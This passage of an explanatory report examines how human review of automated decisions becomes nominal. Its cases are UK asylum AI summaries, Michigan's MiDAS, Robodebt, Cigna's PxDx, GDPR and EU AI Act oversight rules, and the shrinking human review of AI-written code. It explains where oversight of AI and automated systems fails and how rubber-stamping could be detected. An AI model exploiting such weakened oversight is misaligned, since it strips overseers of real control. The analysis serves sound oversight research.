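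The best argument for the drive is that waiting does harm. Most applicants cannot work while they wait, and the government spent about £4 billion supporting them in 2024–25. A refugee who received a correct decision a year sooner benefited greatly. But those who had to appeal against a poor refusal may have waited longer than if the department had taken more care at the start, and the public often paid for their accommodation in the meantime.

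The National Audit Office concluded that faster processing had sometimes reduced quality and had pushed problems into other parts of the system. Tuckett found that the department had made real progress on the backlog, but that no core team was meeting its quality target. Managers had nevertheless raised output targets again in July 2025.

### Trials of AI summaries and policy search

The Home Office has also tried to save time with two AI tools. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's country policy documents and summarises what it finds. Small pilots ran between May and December 2024, and the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who used each tool with staff who did not.

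| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Users who wanted to keep it | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists read every summary before a decision maker saw it, and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how people use summaries that an expert has already approved. The 23 minutes also cover only the decision makers' reading time, not the specialists' checking. In ordinary use, the department will lose some of the saving if it keeps that check, and faulty summaries will reach decision makers if it doesn't.

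The department scored a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality with and without the tools, but this check could have missed a substantial decline. Even if the department had scored all 429 cases in the summary pilot, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates would have been about 11 percentage points.

To test for over-reliance, researchers interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. But people may not notice their own automation bias. The researchers could have tested for it directly by planting errors in some summaries, with a safeguard to stop any wrong decision from taking effect. The summaries also didn't cite passages in the transcript, so decision makers had to search it to verify a point.

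By July 2025 the policy search tool was available in all decision-making units, and 38% of the 252 decision makers in the inspectors' survey had used it. Only six had used the summary tool, which the National Audit Office still described as a trial that December. In March 2026 Norris told Parliament that the department had "piloted" both tools.

Critics want more safeguards. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the campaign group Foxglove called for a halt to the rollout of the summary tool, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that applicants are not told when staff use either tool. The Home Office replies that neither tool can decide a claim and that staff must still open the full policy document. But according to a legal opinion described by EIN, both tools write new text for the decision maker to consider, rather than just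 indexing sources, and applicants may be able to challenge the resulting decisions.

Inspectors found evidence that some staff had gone beyond the approved tools and used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had since dealt with this.

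## Automated benefit and insurance decisions with little or no human checking

The Home Office says its AI tools cannot decide an asylum claim. But in Michigan, and later in Australia, governments let software decide that people had been overpaid benefits, and dropped the staff checks that used to come first. The American insurer Cigna still had a doctor sign each refusal to pay but, according to its own records, the doctors spent about a second on each one. All three systems relied mainly on fixed rules rather than the trained models that people now call AI, but they produced adverse decisions far faster than anyone could check them.

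### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). The agency also laid off many of its staff.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a $5,000 bill. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. Within about a year, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more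 than $69 million.

Employers report wages by the quarter, and many of the disagreements appeared only because the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose someone worked for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the next seven. The averaging made it look as if that person had hidden wages in all seven weeks. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes state records that point to another cause of false accusations, a major fault in importing data that often led the system to accuse people without having the information it needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* describes a hearing at which a state lawyer disclosed that the agency had also run MiDAS on claims from the previous six years.

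The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015, and staff then went back over the old findings.

| Fraud findings re-examined | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | over 20,000 | 93% |
| Computer alone, completed review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the well-known 93% figure, which comes from the first review. The count of 40,195 comes from the State of Michigan, and an 85% error rate means roughly 34,000 of those findings were wrong. The people wrongly flagged had not committed fraud, though some may still have received too much by mistake.

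Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, but nearly half of them were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the staff-involved cases it reversed. Staff who worked from the same averaged figures as the computer were likely to repeat its mistake, however much time they had.

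Appeals caught little of this, since only about 7% of the fraud cases reached anyone outside the process that had produced the finding. People resolved 4,955 cases through appeals, while the other 62,784 went unappealed until the state reviewed them itself.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue in 2019. In 2022 the court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The case ended in a $20 million settlement. The University of Michigan's Ford School notes that the people affected had waited almost nine years by the time the money was due.

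### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging error on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services, which ran the country's welfare payments, launched it in 2015 to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax office records.

Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total. When the department had no payslips for the period, it divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights with no income.

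| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while claiming | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| "Debt" | $0 | $5,850 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,850. Averaging is accurate only for someone whose earnings barely change. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

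Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask an employer for payroll records before they raised a debt. The new system sent letters automatically and left recipients to find payslips that might be five years old. In late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the old rate. Checking each case properly with the old staff would have taken about fifty times the hours available. The department removed the limit on V in the condition V × L ≤ C by cutting L, the time staff spent on a case before the letter went out, to almost zero.

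People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could remake government decisions. From 2016 the tribunal repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, as the minister Bill Shorten told Parliament (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Shorten belonged to the party that had opposed the scheme, but the inquiry's findings support him on this point. The tribunal reasoned that an annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove a debt.

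These rulings cancelled or reopened individual debts but left the scheme running. A decision by the tribunal's first tier bound the department only in that person's case and was not published. An appeal would have taken the case to a second tier, whose decisions were public, but the department did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

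The tribunal corrected the error in individual cases, but the department kept repeating it. Most people who received a letter did not take their case to the tribunal, and those who did could not find out how often others had won.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful the same month. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or almost A$2,000 each. A A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. Most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation.

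A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, started work in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The scheme had faced heavy criticism since the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Holmes reported in July 2023. In passages reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she criticised the rushed launch, the lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and the "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it was not. She also found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal did nothing to hinder it. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Several aim to make departments identify and act on tribunal decisions that raise wider legal problems.

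Lawyers for the victims used evidence from the inquiry to seek more compensation, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna administers or insures health plans for 18 million people. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse would normally screen the claim first. Processing one refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test without reviewing the claim cost less than refusing it.

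More than a decade ago, Cigna began using a list of tests and the diagnoses that justify them, called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software turned down claims that did not match the list and sent them to the company's medical directors, who signed the refusals in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed the system in March 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The two outlets reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

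At 1.2 seconds per refusal, the whole two months of review would have taken about 100 hours. One medical director was listed on a scorecard with 121,000 refusals in the first two months of the year. That is about 3,000 per working day, which would take an hour at that rate. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and 63,000. If the figures cover the same two months, these three doctors signed nearly nine tenths of the refusals.

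With PxDx, refusing a claim cost Cigna no more than paying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to PxDx. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without reading it. It estimated that the change would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review could cost, so the refusals probably saved money only if hardly anyone examined them. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

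Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the file and found that the test had been justified.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone treatment, since they happened after patients had received care. Alan Muney, the doctor who built the system, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that reviewing them all by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

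Cigna gave a fuller defence in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that they would reverse a decision on appeal if new information justified it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

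Cigna has not published its own average review time. A doctor who knows the policy can probably check one code against another in a few seconds, and perhaps check several identical claims at once. That might be enough to confirm that the software applied the list correctly, but it would not show whether an unusual patient needed the test.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under the patients' plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote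 that, under the patients' allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors took 1.2 seconds or that Cigna broke the law. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms covering the services. Three of the six patients could not pursue the complaint about PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had not handled their claims.

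One more patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The stipulation's timetable gives the two sides until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can cover other patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

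### Faulty rules, overloaded reviewers and nominal review

MiDAS and Robodebt removed the human review that came before a decision. Cigna formally kept that review, but if the reported review times are right, it was a review in name only. The remedy also depends on whether the rule was wrong or the reviewers had too little time.

When a rule is wrong, more reviewer hours help only if reviewers are allowed to question the rule. Michigan's staff, for example, got only about half of their findings right. But a fault this large is easy to find. If 85% of findings are wrong, a careful check of ten randomly chosen cases will turn up eight or nine errors on average. A few days of work with real wage records before the launch would have been enough to reveal Michigan's problem, without a review of all 40,195 cases.

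Australia's problem was harder to solve with more checking. Shorten said lawyers had warned early on that the scheme did not comply with the law, and the tribunal later told the department the same thing many times. More correct reviews would have changed little unless someone had the power and the will to stop the letters.

No comparable error rate is public for PxDx. Muney may be right that most of the refusals followed Cigna's policies. Decisions made with only nominal review may still be correct, but the company has little evidence that they are. The low appeal rate does not provide that evidence, since many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of an appeal.

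Cigna's doctors were not simply overwhelmed by PxDx claims either, if an hour a day was enough to sign 3,000 of them. Overload seems more likely elsewhere in the company. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a request for advance approval of treatment and four and a half for a decision on a hospital discharge. Colleagues told one medical director that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Those doctors were reading individual cases under a time target, much as the disability judges worked under an annual quota.

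### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation still needs safeguards in these cases. If it relies on a contract or consent, they must include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

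The article sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

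Courts have applied similar tests. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case involving Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the employees had assessed or how they were qualified. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a bank "draws strongly" to refuse a loan. The decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk at the bank passes on the result.

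A European version of MiDAS would probably fall under the article, and so would PxDx if its doctors had no real influence on the outcome. But a government can authorise automated decisions by law, and the right to human intervention usually depends on the person asking for it. In Michigan about 7% of cases went through appeals, and Cigna expected 5%. If people asked for human intervention after a decision as rarely as that, most mistakes would remain in place.

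In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates both the design and the use of high-risk systems. Providers must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Under the full text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

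Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the act that July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which blames late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the old date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) recounts. The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are:

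- 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as public benefits, employment and asylum.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Public authorities may have longer to comply for systems already in use by then. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists a separate deadline for them of August 2030 in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

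This article has no minimum time or maximum caseload either. Its most concrete staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control, but both could still check too quickly. For other systems, oversight has to be "appropriate and proportionate", and regulators have yet to show how they will judge that. A caseload that left 1.2 seconds per case would probably break the rule, because an overseer could hardly detect an anomaly in that time. A caseload that allowed four minutes per case would be much harder to assess.

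Systems like the three described here might also fall outside the act. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, which fits Robodebt and MiDAS. For health insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing but not claims. The act's preamble also excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 is such a rule, as is the health insurer's list of tests and diagnoses.

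### California's SB 1120 and other state laws

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, has a broader definition that covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" a health insurer uses to decide whether care is medically necessary. Such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

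California already required a licensed professional to make these refusals, and the surviving state claim against Cigna rests on that older provision. SB 1120 adds a description of what the professional must consider, which gives regulators something to verify. Cigna says its directors saw codes, a coverage policy and basic information, and former employees told ProPublica that the directors did not see patient records. An inspector who suspects that a review was nominal could therefore ask for the computer logs and see whether the doctor opened the patient's history.

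SB 1120 does not set a minimum time per review or a maximum caseload. California generally gives insurers five business days to decide non-urgent requests for approval before treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they also push doctors to spend less time on each request if requests surge and the insurer hires nobody.

Other states have since taken several approaches:

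- Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical refusal individually and to use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, in whole or in part, and lets the insurance commissioner audit how companies use them.
- Maryland has rules similar to California's, and insurers there must report whether they used AI in decisions that went against patients.
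- Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds.

None of these laws specifies how long a review should take or how many reviews one doctor may do. Their reach is also limited, because most American workers with insurance through their job belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

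### How a regulator could detect nominal review

The laws mostly concern who reviewed a decision, what that person considered and whether they could have changed it. A company can document the reviewer's qualifications and formal authority without showing that a review took place. After ProPublica described Cigna's PxDx system to Maryland's insurance regulator, the agency replied that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. But the evidence of how quickly doctors reviewed claims came from leaked company records. Regulators could have asked for the monthly scorecards Cigna was already sending its doctors.

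Records of review time are most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but four minutes may be enough for a simple request and far too short for a complicated one. How often reviewers reject the software's proposals is also worth recording, though a rate near zero could mean either that the software is accurate or that the review is nominal. A company could distinguish the two by planting wrongful refusals among the proposals and checking whether reviewers catch them, as long as it stopped those refusals before they reached patients.

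A legal minimum review time would be simpler to enforce, but it would also make review more expensive. If Cigna had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 83 full-time doctors for two months. The company might well have gone back to paying for cheap tests without reviewing the claims. Patients would then have received fewer unexpected bills, but everyone who pays for the plans would have covered more unnecessary tests. Doctors could also satisfy a minimum by leaving a file open while they did something else. A cap on daily cases, like the US limit on how many cervical smear slides one person may screen, is harder to evade this way, although a doctor could still rush through the permitted number.

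## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

Software companies keep much fuller review records than those leaked from Cigna, because their tools log who reviewed each change, when, and whether the reviewer wrote anything. Researchers studied more than two years of these logs at a company that set out to double its output with AI.

### What a pull request is for

A developer who wants to change a program edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. Colleagues can comment on individual lines, ask for revisions, and approve or reject the change. Approving takes the least effort, as granting a patent does for an examiner, because it requires one click, while objecting means writing an explanation and usually reading a revised version later.

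*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists improving the code, spreading knowledge of it and sharing responsibility for it as goals of code review, alongside catching defects.

### The target and the rise in output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on the tools.

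It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The gain had reached about 46% by April 2026, when developers were using AI much more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

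The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

### Twice the load per reviewer

Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Judging by the figures, the number of active developers also grew about 1.5-fold. Hiring did little to relieve reviewers, probably because new engineers wrote code as well as reviewing it.

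The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were 310 by April 2026. The table applies the company's percentages to these two counts.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
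| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on 65 pull requests, up from 39, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person commented on hardly any more than before. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review, so most of the additional changes were approved without a comment or got no human review at all. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

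The queue also grew. In 2025 the delay for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to 66 hours or more, then shrank in early 2026. But for pull requests that received written human comments, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall delay shrank because more changes bypassed this queue, some through automatic approval after an AI review. The company had therefore used all four options open to an overloaded team: it added reviewers, let the queue grow, gave each change less attention and skipped human review for some.

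These figures do not prove that overload caused the decline in human review. The comparison between developers supports the estimates of output, but the review figures track a single company over time, with no comparison group. AI reviewers arrived at about the same time as the target, and managers might have given them more work even without a backlog.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may also have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have made the same comment. AI reviewed 84% of changes, so people would probably have written fewer comments even if they had read as closely as before.

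### Signs that quality held up

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. If weaker review had let through many more bad changes, this share should have risen. At the usage level of April 2026, the modeled growth in reverts per developer is 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

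The researchers also checked whether AI-written changes were followed by more repairs. In the week after merging a change that the company had labelled as AI-written, a developer was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. But the developer was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that the developer was busier rather than that the change was faulty. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points after one week and 0.6 after two, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

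Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared AI-labeled changes with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labeled changes drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first review, but did not need more rounds of revision.

Evidence from open-source projects is similar. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) tracked such projects before and after they adopted AI and found no robust rise in bug-fixing activity or bug reports, and no sign of a broad decline in code quality.

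### What these measures could miss

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change instead of patching it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, so the revert rate could stay steady even if hidden faults increase. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and hard-to-maintain code may cause trouble only when someone tries to extend it. The search for repairs covered two weeks and counted only fixes by the original author.

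Comparing AI-labelled changes with others would also miss a decline in human review that affected both groups equally. The audit of disability judges had the same problem. Human review could have weakened for both groups because, after the target was set, automated review covered 82% of pull requests, whether or not the author was using AI that month. The comparison could also be skewed if developers used AI mainly for safer changes.

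Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which could be a sign of harm. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had just introduced. Some of the growth may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which made fixes easier for the researchers to identify.

Still, the reassuring measures may be accurate. Before the surge, reviewers already approved half of all changes without a comment, so some of the lost review may not have been catching much. The changes that skipped human review may have been mostly simple ones, and the AI reviewers presumably caught some of what people no longer looked for. A sudden collapse in quality now looks unlikely, but a slower decline is still possible. The company could check for one by blindly re-reviewing some changes that passed without a comment.

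### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrank at each step towards finished software:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, relative to no AI |
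|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. A simplified version with equal weights is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

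Y is the output of the stage, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1 and only X doubles, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X would raise Y by only 26%, because the same people still have to do their share of the work.

This is consistent with human review limiting output, but planning and managing releases also take human effort and could limit it too. The biggest drop in the table, from lines of code to files changed, comes before anyone reviews a pull request. Demand may also matter. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

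The study also can't measure whether review became worse. A bottleneck might even mean that reviewers are still checking changes before letting them through. At the company with the doubling target, more changes got through partly because fewer waited for human review.

### How people review AI-written changes elsewhere

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. No review was recorded for 61% of them, only AI agents reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

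People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests, about the same as the 31% for human authors in the same projects. The study counted an approval without comment as no review, so both figures understate how often someone looked.

The kind of review differed more than the amount. Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of those by human authors had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human authors' work. Giving such instructions is closer to supervising an agent's actions than to judging its code, so a count of human comments would mix the two.

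*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a wider gap in open-source AI research projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 software practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in the summer of 2026. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% of those who answered said more often than before, and 19% said less often. One developer they interviewed said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."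 Only about 9% of those invited took part in the survey, and people under pressure may have been more likely to respond.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. If that time includes waiting, the rise could reflect longer queues rather than closer reading.

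### How well AI reviewers catch defects

Whether it was safe to replace human reviewers depends largely on what the AI reviewers catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half had surfaced after merging. The AI reviewers saw the original change without being told it contained a bug.

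The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A model from about five months earlier scored 47.7%. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Human and AI reviewers together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people found plus 64.2% of the rest. But the test does not show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the researchers chose the cases so that people had caught exactly half. The test also leaves out any bug that nobody has found yet.

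The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. They also did worse on larger changes, which is a concern at a company where the typical change has grown by three quarters. They were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. If a company leaves most reviews to AI, its code may therefore gradually become harder to maintain, and counting reverts would not reveal this.

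A harder test used 90 AI-written patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the usual tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, on the highest of the three effort settings they tried, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. On low effort it accepted 37 of the wrong ones. If one patch in six (17%) is wrong before review, high-effort review would reduce the share to about 9% of accepted patches. The true result may be better, because the stricter tests may have demanded something that the original task did not for 32 of the wrong patches.

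Results from everyday use are less encouraging, though they rely on indirect measures. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. In most of the adoption patterns they found, AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review. Most combinations of people and AI showed more warning signs than human review alone. However, one of those signs is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes, which is always true of an AI reviewer that checks everything. The difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made review worse.

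AI review may also increase the amount of work to be reviewed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the level in comparable projects, while those from bots grew in number and size. In the condition V × L ≤ C, AI review can reduce L, the human hours each change needs, but it may also raise V, the number of changes, so it may not be a reliable alternative to limiting output.

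The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed mostly liked AI review, and 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their own reviewing. But developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who did not, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to use it.

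## People approving the actions of AI agents

A code reviewer reads a finished change, which the team can still reject or undo. An AI agent also runs commands, sends messages and changes files while it works, and some of these actions are irreversible or leave no trace in the finished product. Many agents therefore ask a person for permission before acting.

### How one person comes to face hundreds of requests

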